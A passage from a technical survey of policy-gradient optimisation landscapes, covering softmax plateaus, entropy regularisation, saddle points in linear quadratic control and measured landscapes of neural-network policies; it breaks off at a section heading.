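A faster rate is impossible with bounded step sizes, because the gradient also has an upper limit near the optimum. Let Δ be the difference between the best and second-best rewards. The gap is at least Δ times the total probability of all the suboptimal actions, so that total is at most δ/Δ. The gradient component for the best action is at most δ, and the other components together have length at most δ/Δ. Hence

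‖∇J‖ ≤ (√2/Δ) · δ.

One update can therefore reduce the gap by at most a constant times δ². Mei and colleagues conclude that the gap is at least Δ²/(6t) for any step sizes up to 1 and large enough t. They prove a similar lower bound for every Markov decision process.

Both bounds scale as 1/t, but their constants are very different. In the example with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0.9, starting from equal probabilities, the bounds on the gap are 0.0017/t and 20/t. The actual gap approaches 1.25/t, so halving it takes twice as many updates. Progress slows because J gets flatter as the better action's logit goes to infinity. This is usually tolerable, because the policy is already good by then. The factor c² matters more, because it can delay learning while the policy is still poor.

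### A detour through the second-best action

Mei and colleagues demonstrate the delay with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They use exact gradients and a step size of 2/5, and compare two starting policies that both choose the worst action 94 per cent of the time. The first starts with probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and after 100 updates chooses the best action with a probability of about 0.97. The second starts with (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

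The slow run goes roughly as follows.

| Updates | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.030 | 0.877 |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| 7,600 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.949 |

At the start, J is so low that the best and second-best actions both have large advantages, 0.851 and 0.751. But the gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, and the second-best action is five times as likely as the best. Its logit therefore rises more than four times as fast, and the policy soon chooses it most of the time.

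The best action's probability then keeps falling for many more updates. As long as the agent sometimes takes the worst action, J stays slightly below 0.9, so the second-best action still has a positive advantage. Its probability is close to 1, so even a small advantage raises its logit faster than that of the best action. Mei and colleagues prove that the decline ends when the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst action's reaches

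(r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)),

which is 4 here. Reducing the difference between the two best rewards raises this threshold and makes the detour longer.

After 2,000 updates, the best action has an advantage of 0.1 and a probability of 0.004, so the slope for its logit is 0.0004. The policy is on the same kind of plateau as in the two-action example. It leaves the plateau slowly at first and then quickly, because the slope grows with the probability. Once the two good actions are equally likely, the probability of the best one reaches 95 per cent after only about 300 more updates.

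The upper bound greatly overstates the delay. With c = 0.0038, it guarantees a gap below 0.05 only after about 7 million updates, but the run gets there in about 7,600. Still, the delay does depend on the starting policy, because the two runs differ only in which good action was initially more likely.

### When each state waits for the next

In problems with many states, these delays can compound. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that softmax policy gradient could be exponentially slow, and Li and colleagues proved it. In their theorem, gradients are exact, all actions start with equal probability and training starts equally often in every state. For any γ between 0.96 and 1 and any sufficiently large number of states |S|, there is a problem with at most three actions per state in which gradient ascent needs at least

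(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average gap below 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and η can be any step size below (1−γ)²/5. The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The problem centres on a chain of main states, numbered so that the agent moves towards lower numbers. In each main state s, the agent has three options.

- **Stop.** The agent collects about 0.5 and the episode effectively ends.
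- **Continue.** The agent gets nothing now and moves, through an intermediate state, to state s−1.
- **Gamble.** The agent collects slightly less than for stopping. With a small probability it moves to the intermediate state before s−2, and otherwise the episode effectively ends.

Continuing is the best choice in every state, because the end of the chain gives a reward of nearly 1. But it beats stopping only if the policy has already learned to continue in later states. Until then, gradient ascent makes "continue" less and less likely in state s.

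Once the policy has learned to continue in state s−2, gambling in state s becomes slightly better than stopping, so the policy comes to favour gambling there. Gambling plays the same role as the action with reward 0.9 in the three-action example. By the time continuing is worthwhile, its probability is tiny, and so is its gradient. The longer continuing takes to become worthwhile, the smaller this probability gets. Li and colleagues show that the learning time of state s is at least on the order of the learning time of state s−2 to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if state 1 takes 1,000 updates, this bound gives 32,000 for state 3, 5.6 million for state 5 and 13 billion for state 7.

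Learning is also slow at the end of the chain, because Li and colleagues replace each of the last two states with many identical copies. Each copy receives a small share of the visits, so its gradient is small.

The theorem is consistent with the 1/t upper bound, because that bound contains c, the lowest probability of a best action, which can be extremely small in this problem. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee that plain softmax policy gradient converges at a reasonable speed, even with good coverage.

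The result is less informative about ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues chose the rewards to delay learning at each state as long as possible. They also require the number of states |S| to be at least a constant times 1/(1−γ)⁶, which is a trillion times that constant when γ = 0.99, and they do not specify the constants. Milder forms of the delay could still occur in ordinary tasks, since an early decision often becomes worthwhile only after the agent has learned to make good later ones.

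### Rescaling the gradient

Softmax plateaus have low curvature as well as small gradients. In the two-action example, the size of the curvature never exceeds the slope. A constant step size small enough to be safe where J is most curved is therefore far too small where J is nearly flat.

Mei, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization*, replace the constant β with a function β(θ) that bounds the curvature near the current parameters. The step size is then proportional to 1/β(θ). For softmax policies, β(θ) is proportional to the length of the gradient, so the update becomes

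θ ← θ + η ∇J/‖∇J‖,

which moves the parameters by the same distance η every time. With exact gradients, the gap then shrinks exponentially in t. This does not contradict the 1/t lower bound, which applies only to bounded multiples of the gradient. Near the optimum, the rescaled update multiplies the gradient by an ever larger number.

The difference is large even in small problems. In the two-action example, plain gradient ascent with η = 2/5 takes about 2,700 updates to raise the better action's probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Moving the logit difference d by 0.4 per update takes 23 updates. In the slow three-action run, rescaled steps of length 0.4 would follow the same detour but bring the two good actions level after about 30 updates instead of 7,600.

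Dividing the whole gradient by its length may not be enough when different states need very different step sizes. The natural gradient (explained in a later section) removes the probability factor from each action separately. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it finds a policy within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 20,000 updates, so the exponential delay comes from the plain gradient update, not the decision problem.

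These results are for exact gradients. When the agent estimates the gradient from episodes, rescaling multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the agent needs no fewer episodes to tell them apart.

### When the agent almost never reaches the reward

The second kind of plateau comes from the states the agent visits. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with their chain of H + 2 states, where only the far end gives a reward. The policy is a table of action probabilities, so its gradient lacks the factor of the best action's probability that appears with softmax logits.

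A simplified chain of H decisions, extending the earlier two-decision example J = pq, shows why J is so flat. All H decisions must be correct to earn a reward of 1, so J is the product p₁p₂…p_H, where pᵢ is the probability of the correct choice at step i. The derivative with respect to one probability is the product of all the others, and each further derivative with respect to a different probability removes one more factor. With H = 20 and every pᵢ equal to ¼, the slope with respect to each pᵢ is about 4 × 10⁻¹² and each nonzero second derivative is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so curvature is hardly easier to detect than slope.

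For the original chain, Agarwal and colleagues set γ = H/(H + 1) and consider any policy that gives every action a positive probability and the correct action a probability below ¼ in every state. They prove that all derivatives up to order

H/(40 log(2H)) − 1

have size at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy's return is far below the optimum, by roughly H/8 or more. They conclude that methods for escaping saddle points do not by themselves lead to a global optimum, since such methods rely on the same derivatives.

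The proposition's bound covers the gradient only when H is at least 562, and the Hessian only when H is at least 900. At H = 900, the bound on both is about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Below H = 900, the proposition implies nothing about curvature, although the derivatives can be negligible at H = 20 in the simplified chain.

The two kinds of plateau need different remedies. On a softmax plateau, the agent still reaches the relevant state, and rescaling can turn a small gradient into a useful step. On the chain, an exact gradient would also point in a useful direction, but an agent that learns from experience can't practically measure it. In the simplified chain with H = 20, the agent earns its first reward after about 10¹² episodes on average. Until then every return is zero, so the REINFORCE estimate of the gradient is zero and rescaling it has no effect. Agarwal and colleagues add that even exact calculations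 might run into numerical problems at this scale.

Deliberate exploration solves the problem, and so does starting some episodes further along the chain. If episodes are equally likely to start at each of the 20 positions in the simplified chain, the slope for the last choice is at least 1/20. Once the agent has learned that choice, the slope for the one before it grows, so the agent learns the chain from the end back to the start. Better coverage of the states would do little for Li and colleagues' problem, because training there already starts equally often in every state.

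### Entropy regularisation and the gridworld experiment

Practitioners often add an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. In a one-state problem, the new objective is

J_τ = E[ r(a) − τ log π(a) ],

where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The usual explanation was that the bonus helps the agent explore. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested whether it also makes the landscape easier to climb.

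One experiment used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent started at the top left, with the best reward in one corner and a smaller reward in another. The policy was a softmax with separate logits for each cell, and the gradient was computed exactly, so sampling noise could not affect the result. About 25 per cent of random initial policies still ended at a suboptimal policy. With an entropy bonus that was gradually reduced during training, none did.

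The researchers moved the policy parameters a small distance forwards and backwards along random directions and measured the objective J at both points. The difference between the two values gives the slope in that direction, and their sum minus twice the original value gives the curvature. Around a suboptimal solution, the slope was negligible and the curvatures were small and negative. With the entropy bonus, J increased in many directions from the same point. J also dipped into a valley along a straight line between the suboptimal and optimal solutions. With a more random policy and the bonus, the valley disappeared, and in some cases J rose all the way along the line.

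The experiment was good evidence that entropy changes the geometry rather than just reducing noise, but weaker evidence about what stopped the failed runs. All episodes began in one cell, so the convergence guarantee for softmax policies did not apply, and a very long plateau can look like a local optimum. A straight line is also only one of many paths, as Ahmed and colleagues warned, and Müller and Montúfar later showed that at least one path to an optimal policy never goes down.

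Ahmed and colleagues also varied the randomness of policies for simulated robots. In two walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, more random policies reached high rewards sooner, but the effects on the landscape differed between environments.

### What theory confirmed about entropy

A year later, Mei and colleagues proved that entropy regularisation speeds up convergence even with exact gradients. Without the bonus, the best policy lies at infinite logits, where J is flat. With it, the best policy in a one-state problem is softmax(r/τ), which has finite logits, and the objective curves downwards around it. The corresponding inequality is

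‖∇J_τ‖ ≥ C(θ) · √δ_τ,

where δ_τ is the gap in the regularised objective and C(θ) = √(2τ) · minₐ π(a). Near the optimum, √δ_τ is much larger than δ_τ, so the gradient stays stronger as the gap closes. Each update now removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, which optimisation theorists call a linear rate, although the gap shrinks exponentially in t. Mei and colleagues prove this for general Markov decision processes when training starts in every state with positive probability.

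The regularised optimum differs from the optimum of J. For the three-action problem, τ = 0.1 gives the best action a probability of only 0.73, so J is 0.973 instead of 1. Reducing τ to 0.02 raises J to 0.9993.

But a smaller τ also weakens the guarantee, because C(θ) contains the smallest action probability. At the regularised optimum, the worst action has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ for τ = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for τ = 0.02. With the largest step size in Mei and colleagues' theorem, the guaranteed time to halve the distance to the optimum is about 7,700 updates in the first case and more than 10¹⁹ in the second. A guaranteed linear rate can therefore be too slow to be useful, although actual convergence may be much faster because such an unlikely action hardly affects J.

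Mei and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with the bias. One is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most likely, then remove the bonus. The bound on the first stage grows like e^(1/τ). The other is to reduce τ gradually, roughly as 1/log t, which resembles what Ahmed and colleagues did. Mei and colleagues have only partial results for this second method, in the one-state case.

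The bonus does not remove plateaus, either. With it, the slope for the logit of action a is

π(a) · [ r(a) − τ log π(a) − J_τ ].

The term −τ log π(a) favours rare actions. At the low point of the slow three-action run, τ = 0.1 would raise the bracket for the best action from 0.1 to about 0.65. But π(a) still multiplies the bracket, and π(a) log π(a) goes to zero as π(a) does, so the landscape is flat wherever an action is rare enough.

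A stronger penalty, the log barrier, avoids this. It adds a multiple of log π(a), averaged over all states and actions, to the objective. It contributes (λ/|S|)(1/|A| − π(a)) to the slope, where λ sets its strength, and this term does not vanish when π(a) goes to zero. Agarwal and colleagues use it to prove a bound polynomial in the size of the problem, the horizon, the coverage coefficient and 1/ε. They doubted that the usual entropy bonus could achieve the same.

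An entropy bonus does not solve the chain problem either. The policy with the highest entropy takes each of the four actions with probability ¼ and still almost never reaches the end. Mei and colleagues point out more generally that an entropy bonus encourages randomness regardless of what the agent has yet to learn.

### Beyond the softmax and the tabular case

Recent work supports the doubt about entropy. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) state in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* that no polynomial guarantee exists for a softmax policy with the usual entropy bonus. Their own bound on the number of samples, which is explicit in every parameter, grows exponentially with a power of 1/(1−γ). An upper bound cannot prove that training is slow, but they also plot the regularised objective for a problem with one state and two actions and find large flat areas far from the optimum.

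They propose to change the policy's formula instead. A softmax makes an action's probability fall exponentially as its logit drops below the others. Their alternative, based on Tsallis divergences, makes it fall as a power of the difference. With two actions whose logits differ by 45, a softmax gives the worse one a probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the Tsallis version with parameter α = 0.5 gives it about 0.001. With a matching regulariser, the number of samples their guarantee requires becomes polynomial, even for the original objective J. The polynomial is steep, with a factor of up to ε⁻¹² for the best α, and the theorem covers only tabular policies.

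Their experiments with neural networks are encouraging but small. They put the new formula and regulariser into PPO and ran 25 seeds on two tasks. On a pole-balancing task, values of α below 1 beat standard PPO, and the margin grew as they added noise to the rewards. On DeepSea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to the main reward, α = 0.7 did best on the largest grids. No single α was best everywhere, so α is an extra setting to tune.

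Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend the linear rate to continuous states and actions. Their policies' logits are linear in a fixed set of features. They mainly assume that the same features can express every policy's action values, up to a term that depends only on the state. They also need conditions on the features that keep the parameters bounded during training. The convergence speed depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how strongly parameter changes affect the policy. They prove that this eigenvalue stays above a positive number determined by the starting point.

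This result applies to exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption will not always hold in practice. The result shows that the linear rate does not require a separate logit for every state and action, but it does not cover neural networks that learn their own features.

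## Do policy objectives have genuine saddle points? The case of linear control

Policy objectives can have genuine saddle points, and theorists have proved where they lie in linear control. When the agent observes the full state, every stationary point is optimal under mild conditions. Saddle points appear when it receives only noisy measurements and needs a memory, and at some of them the Hessian is entirely zero. Control theory minimises a cost, so an escape direction here is one with negative curvature.

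### The linear quadratic regulator

In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, and the agent observes all of them. The action u is also a list of numbers, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The cost of an episode is the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all time steps. The first term penalises distance from zero and the second penalises effort. The best policy is linear, u = −Kx, so the landscape is the expected cost C(K) as a function of the matrix K. If A and B are known, engineers can find the best K by solving an algebraic equation, the Riccati equation, without any gradient descent. LQR is therefore a useful test of policy gradient, because the right answer is known.

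A one-dimensional case shows the shape of C. Let xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, with Q = R = 1, x₀ = ±1 and u = −kx. Each step multiplies the state by 1 − k, and summing the geometric series gives

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (k(2 − k)) for 0 < k < 2.

For any other k the state never settles and the cost is infinite. Where the cost is finite, its slope is 2(k² + k − 1)/(k²(2 − k)²), which is zero only at k = 0.618, where the cost reaches its minimum of 1.618.

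With more dimensions the landscape is less simple. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, show that with three or more state dimensions, two matrices K can both have finite cost while their average has infinite cost. C is therefore not convex in general. But they also prove a form of gradient domination, by comparing advantages much as in the tabular proof:

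C(K) − C(K*) ≤ ‖Σ*‖ / (μ²σ) · ‖∇C(K)‖².

Here K* is the optimal policy, Σ* is the expected sum of xxᵀ along its trajectories, σ is the smallest eigenvalue of R, and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x₀x₀ᵀ over starting states. If μ is positive, every stationary point of the LQR objective is an optimal policy.

The coverage condition on μ requires the starting states to vary in every direction of the state space. It fails if, for example, they all lie on one line through zero. Random disturbances during the episode would also provide this coverage.

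The gradient appears squared in this inequality, so if the curvature were bounded, gradient descent would converge at a linear rate, as it does for softmax policies with entropy regularisation. But in LQR the curvature is unbounded, because the cost goes to infinity at the edge of stability. In the one-dimensional case, the curvature is 6.1 at the optimum and about 5,000 at k = 1.9, where the slope is 250. A step size of 0.16 would suit the curvature at the optimum, but from k = 1.9 it would send k to about −38, where the system is unstable.

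*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains the standard remedy, which is to consider only policies whose cost is below a fixed level. For any such level the curvature is bounded, which is enough to prove a linear convergence rate. The safe step size therefore depends on the starting policy's cost. Fazel and colleagues also prove convergence when the agent doesn't know A and B and estimates the gradient by running slightly perturbed copies of K. The number of trajectories needed is polynomial in the relevant quantities. All of these results require a starting policy that already stabilises the system.

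### A local optimum from a nonlinear policy

A richer policy class can introduce local optima even though the control problem stays the same. Chen and Agazzi (2021), in *A Homotopic Approach to Policy Gradients for Linear Quadratic Regulators*, construct an example with a one-dimensional system, xₜ₊₁ = uₜ, in which the agent simply chooses its next state. The best choice is always u = 0. Their policy is

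u = θ₀x + θ₁F(x),

where F(x) is −0.5|x| plus three narrow triangular spikes. The class contains the optimal policy, at θ₀ = θ₁ = 0, but the cost also has a local minimum at θ₀ = 0, θ₁ = 1.

Nearly all episodes start at one of two states close to −2. With θ₁ = 1, the tallest spike sends the agent from these states to exactly 1.5 and 1.8, the tips of the other two spikes. From the tip at 1.5 the agent moves to −0.55, but from just beside the spike it would move to about −0.75, which is more costly. Any small change to the two parameters moves at least one trajectory off its tip, which raises the cost. With a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 0.1, the cost at this local minimum is about 80 per cent above the optimum.

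The problem meets the first of Bhandari and Russo's two conditions, that the policy class is closed under policy improvement, because the improved policy is always u = 0. It fails the second because the value of the next state has a narrow dip at each tip, which gives the one-step problem a bad local optimum. The local minimum is also a kink, where the cost rises at least linearly in every direction, so neither the gradient nor the Hessian exists there.

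The example is contrived, so we can infer little from it about how often such traps occur. In the numerical version, the two smaller spikes are 0.001 wide, and the share of episodes that may start anywhere else is below 10⁻¹².

Chen and Agazzi avoid the trap by starting with a discount factor of 0, for which doing nothing is optimal, and raising it in small steps, so that each optimum lies close to the next. They prove this works for policies that are linear in their parameters and can represent the optimal policy at every discount factor, assuming exact gradients and infinitesimal steps. The result covers certain two-layer networks in which only the output weights are trained, but not networks in which all weights are trained.

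### Adding noise and memory

In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the agent receives a noisy measurement y instead of the state. The usual version runs in continuous time, where x′ is the rate of change of x:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w, y = Cx + v.

Here C is a matrix that determines what the agent measures, and w and v are random noise. The cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. One noisy measurement is a poor guide to the state, so the controller keeps a memory ξ, which it updates from the measurements and uses to choose the action:

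ξ′ = A_K ξ + B_K y, u = C_K ξ.

The parameters are the three matrices A_K, B_K and C_K. In the classical solution, the memory holds a running estimate of the state, computed by a Kalman filter, and the action is this estimate multiplied by the LQR gain. The estimate has as many numbers as the state. A controller with a memory of this size is called full-order, and one with a smaller memory is called reduced-order. A larger memory than full-order cannot lower the cost further.

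A controller is minimal if no smaller memory could produce the same behaviour. This requires that the measurements can influence every part of the memory and that every part can influence the action, since any part that fails either condition is redundant.

The parameters also have a symmetry, since doubling every number in the controller's memory and halving the weights that turn memory into action leaves its behaviour unchanged. More generally, any invertible matrix T gives an equivalent controller with parameters T A_K T⁻¹, T B_K and C_K T⁻¹. The optimum is therefore a continuous family of controllers, with zero curvature along the family. Zheng, Sun and colleagues compute the Hessian at the optimum of a standard two-state example. Four of its eight eigenvalues are zero because of this symmetry. The other four range from 6.36 to about 811,000, so a step size safe for the steepest direction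 makes very slow progress in the shallowest of these four.

In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, Zheng, Tang and Li (2021) prove that every stationary point of the full-order cost that corresponds to a minimal controller is globally optimal. They also prove that the stabilising full-order controllers form at most two separate regions, and that a change of the controller's state coordinates maps one onto the other. When there are two, small steps cannot cross between them, but this does not put the optimum out of reach because each region contains one.

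Any bad stationary point must therefore have redundant memory. Such points are easy to construct by starting with a stationary controller that has a smaller memory and adding a memory state that receives no input and does not affect the action. Changing only the new state's input weight has no effect because the action does not depend on that state. Changing only its output weight has no effect because the state stays at zero. The gradient therefore remains zero, and the new state can affect the cost only if both weights change.

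### A saddle in three parameters

The simplest case has one state and one memory state, with all noise intensities and cost weights equal to 1:

x′ = −x + u + w, y = x + v, ξ′ = −aξ + by, u = cξ.

Here a is the decay rate of the memory, b its input weight and c its output weight. The system is stable without control, so the controller may do nothing. The cost follows from the long-run averages p = E[x²], r = E[xξ] and q = E[ξ²]. In the long run these stop changing, which gives three equations:

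1. 2p = 1 + 2cr
2. (1 + a)r = bp + cq
3. 2aq = 2br + b²

The cost is p + c²q. Solving for the three averages and writing m for the product bc gives

cost = ½ + m[a + (a + 3)m − m²] / [2(1 + a)(a − m)],

provided that a > −1 and m < a, so that the system is stable. Zheng, Tang and Li give the same cost in a different form. As expected from relabelling, b and c enter only through their product. For small b and c,

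cost ≈ ½ + bc / (2(1 + a)).

At b = c = 0 all three slopes are zero, so doing nothing is a stationary point for every positive a. The only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one in b and c, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and ±1/(2(1 + a)), and this point is a strict saddle. The cost falls if b and c move away from zero with opposite signs, so that the controller pushes against the measured displacement, and rises if they have the same sign.

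| Controller | a | b | c | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| Input weight only | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| Same signs | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5026 |
| Opposite signs | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4976 |
| Optimal | 1.828 | 0.414 | −0.414 | 0.4853 |

The optimal controller comes from the two Riccati equations, which here both reduce to z² + 2z − 1 = 0. The positive solution, z = √2 − 1, is the magnitude of both b and c, and a = 1 + 2z. This controller improves on doing nothing by only 3 per cent, because the system is already stable and the measurement is noisy.

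Near the saddle, gradient descent makes b − c grow exponentially and b + c shrink, so it leaves the saddle unless b and c start exactly equal. But the growth can be slow. The negative curvature is −0.25 at a = 1 and only −0.005 at a = 99, where the memory decays so quickly that small weights have little effect.

### When the Hessian vanishes

In the scalar example the mixed derivative is never zero, but in larger systems it can be. The added memory state computes a weighted average of recent measurements, and its decay rate determines how fast the weights decline. Feeding this average back to the action usually changes the cost in proportion to bc. But at certain decay rates the helpful and harmful effects cancel exactly, and the mixed derivative is zero.

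Zheng, Sun and colleagues give an example with two states in which this happens at a decay rate of 0.5. If both memory states of a do-nothing controller have this rate, the Hessian is zero, so the point is a high-order saddle. If one of the rates is 0.1 instead, the controller still does nothing, but the Hessian has eigenvalues of ±0.0561 and the saddle is strict.

This suggests that an algorithm can escape a high-order saddle by changing the decay rate of a redundant memory state, which turns the saddle into a strict one without changing the controller's behaviour. Zheng, Sun and colleagues' method takes this approach.

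1. Run gradient descent until the gradient is small.
2. Check whether the controller is close to having redundant memory. If not, stop, because it should be close to optimal.
3. Otherwise, remove the redundant memory states and replace them with disconnected ones that have a random decay rate.
4. Add a small random change to all the parameters and continue gradient descent.

In a test that started near the high-order saddle, this method escaped faster than plain gradient descent and faster than either random change alone. The evidence comes from this one example, and the paper proves no convergence rate. It also leaves open whether some suboptimal points have zero mixed derivatives at every decay rate, in which case the method would fail.

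### Every local minimum is global

In September 2026, Zheng and Tang proved in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that every local minimum of the full-order cost is globally optimal. They also showed that adding a disconnected, stable memory state to any suboptimal controller creates a direction of negative curvature for almost every decay rate of that state. If the original controller is stationary, the enlarged controller is a strict saddle. A suboptimal stationary point of the full-order cost always has redundant memory that such a state can replace, so it can be converted to a strict saddle without enlarging the controller.

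The proof connects the curvature to a classical way of making the problem convex. The Youla parameterisation describes every stabilising controller by a stable linear filter instead of by memory matrices. The cost is a convex quadratic function of this filter, so a zero derivative with respect to the filter guarantees a global optimum. Zheng and Tang write this derivative as a matrix of functions R(s) and show that a controller is optimal among controllers of all sizes exactly when R(s) is zero for all s.

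They then calculate the Hessian after adding a memory state with decay rate a. The second derivative along a change in its input weights b and output weights c is proportional to a product of b, R(a) and c. In the scalar example, R contains the function 1/(4(1 + s)), which accounts for the mixed derivative of 1/(2(1 + a)). Reversing the sign of c reverses the sign of the curvature, so whenever R(a) is nonzero, the cost curves down in one direction and up in another. Each entry of R is a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many decay rates. A randomly chosen rate avoids these with probability one.

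The result about local minima needs one more step for those with redundant memory, since the 2021 theorem already covers the rest. In such a controller, relabelling can make the remaining connections to the redundant states as weak as desired without changing the cost, and the decay rates of those states can also vary slightly. The controller remains a local minimum throughout, so these changes create no negative curvature. In the limit, the redundant states are disconnected and R must be zero over a whole range of decay rates. R is then zero everywhere, so the controller is optimal.

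The theorem does not guarantee fast escape. In the two-state example, a decay rate of 0.51 avoids the bad value of 0.5, but the negative curvature is only about −0.0006. The LQG cost also lacks gradient domination. Unlike the LQR cost, it can stay finite as the controller approaches the edge of stability, so it does not always act as a barrier that keeps gradient descent among stable controllers.

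### Controllers with too little memory

Zheng and Tang show with two examples that the full-order condition matters. Both systems have two states, but the controller has only one memory state. In the first, an undamped oscillator, the best such controller has a cost of 5.657, while the best full-order controller has a cost of 5.601. Gradient descent can find the best controller with one memory state, but that class is too small to include the better full-order controller.

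In the second example, the force acts on both states, and the stabilising controllers fall into regions that relabelling does not connect. One kind of region has a minimum cost of about 7.44 and the other about 17.97. The higher minimum is a local minimum, with positive curvature in every direction except the flat one due to relabelling, and its controller has no redundant memory.

Adding a disconnected memory state turns both of these controllers into strict saddles. Zheng and Tang checked this numerically for decay rates from 0.01 to 10 and found negative curvature throughout. The extra state also provides a test for global optimality, because a controller that is still a local minimum after the addition is globally optimal. This test does not require knowing the size of the system.

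### What carries over to neural networks

The mechanism that creates these saddles also applies to recurrent networks, which have a memory like an LQG controller but update it nonlinearly. Suppose we add a tanh memory unit that starts each episode at zero, has no bias, and has incoming and outgoing weights of zero. Changing only its incoming weights or only its outgoing weights leaves the policy unchanged, as in the scalar example. Any stationary point of the smaller network therefore remains stationary in the larger one, where it may become a saddle.

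The relabelling symmetry carries over only partly to neural policies. A linear memory allows any invertible T, but tanh units generally allow only reordering and sign changes. A neural policy can still have other flat directions, such as adding the same constant to every softmax logit.

The global guarantee does not carry over to neural policies, because its proof depends on linear dynamics, quadratic costs and the convex Youla description. Designers also rarely know how much memory the task needs, so the reduced-order examples may be a better guide than the full-order theorem. Adding a disconnected memory unit to a network whose training has stalled could still reveal an escape direction, but failure to find one would not prove that the policy is optimal.

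Small departures from linearity are easier to handle. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) proves that when the dynamics are close to linear and the agent observes the full state, policy gradient reaches the global minimum if it starts from the solution to the linear problem. The cost behaves well in a region around that starting point, so the proof does not need it to behave well everywhere. The result does not cover systems like a walking robot, whose dynamics change abruptly each time a foot touches the ground.

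## What does the landscape look like when neural-network policies are measured?

Researchers measure the landscape of a neural-network policy by changing the network's parameters slightly and recording the effect on the return, or by estimating the gradient and the Hessian from sampled experience. They have found plateaus, sudden drops, noise and a few directions of very high curvature, but have learned much less about saddle points.

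### What a two-dimensional plot can show

Researchers often plot a two-dimensional slice of the landscape. They pick two directions u and v in parameter space, run the policy with parameters θ + xu + yv for a grid of values of x and y, and plot the average return as height. For a network with 5,000 parameters, this leaves out 4,998 independent directions.

Random slices can also hide large differences in curvature. The curvature of J along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀHu, and for a random u its expected value is the average eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Suppose the gradient is zero and J has a curvature of −1,000 in 100 directions and 0 in the other 4,900. The curvature along a random direction is then about −20, give or take 3, so nearly every slice shows a gently rounded hill. If one of the flat directions instead had a curvature of +1,000, the point would be a strict saddle, but the expected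 curvature would only rise to −19.8 and nearly every slice would still show a hill.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares trajectory optimisation with policy optimisation for controlling simulated bodies such as Hopper and Humanoid. Trajectory optimisation chooses the torques for every time step directly, and its landscapes became noisier or gained more peaks as the episodes got longer. Plots around policies trained with PPO and SAC showed almost spherical optima. The contrast suggests that optimising a policy is easier, but a round plot is weak evidence that the curvature is similar in all directions.

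In the widest survey, *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the landscape along random directions around trained PPO policies in 27 environments. They scaled each direction to match the size of the network's weights, because the same absolute change can have a large effect on small weights and almost none on large ones. Simple control tasks had wide peaks. Atari games with rare rewards had surfaces that were flat, spiky or both. The plot for Private Eye, for example, has a large region of zero reward and a much higher peak far from the trained policy. We would expect flat regions like this from the chain problem.

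Sullivan and colleagues retrained agents with 18 random seeds in four of the environments and got very similar plots each time. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of each plotted point averaged 65 per cent of the mean reward, so some of the spikes may be sampling noise. The researchers also chose the range of each plot by hand to highlight interesting features.

### How accurately agents measure the slope

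An agent in training has far less data than these plots require. With default settings, PPO collects about 2,000 steps of experience before each policy update. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared gradient estimates from samples of about this size and found that they agreed poorly. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two estimates, which is 1 if the estimates point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

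Gradient estimates that agree poorly with each other can still be useful. Each one is the true gradient plus independent noise. If the noise has R times the squared length of the true gradient, the cosine between two estimates is about 1/(1 + R), and the cosine between one estimate and the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + R). Two estimates with a cosine of only 0.1 therefore each have a cosine of about 0.32 with the true gradient, compared with a typical magnitude of 0.014 for a random direction in 5,000 dimensions. With 500 times as much data, R falls from 9 to 0.018 and the cosine between two estimates rises to 0.98. This is why studies that need a precise gradient use about a million steps.

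Ilyas and colleagues also compared the landscape of the true reward with those of the surrogate objectives used by PPO and its predecessor TRPO, and found that they did not match. An update can therefore improve the surrogate and still lower the return. Several later studies measure the curvature of the surrogate, so their findings may not hold for the true reward.

### Cliffs along the gradient

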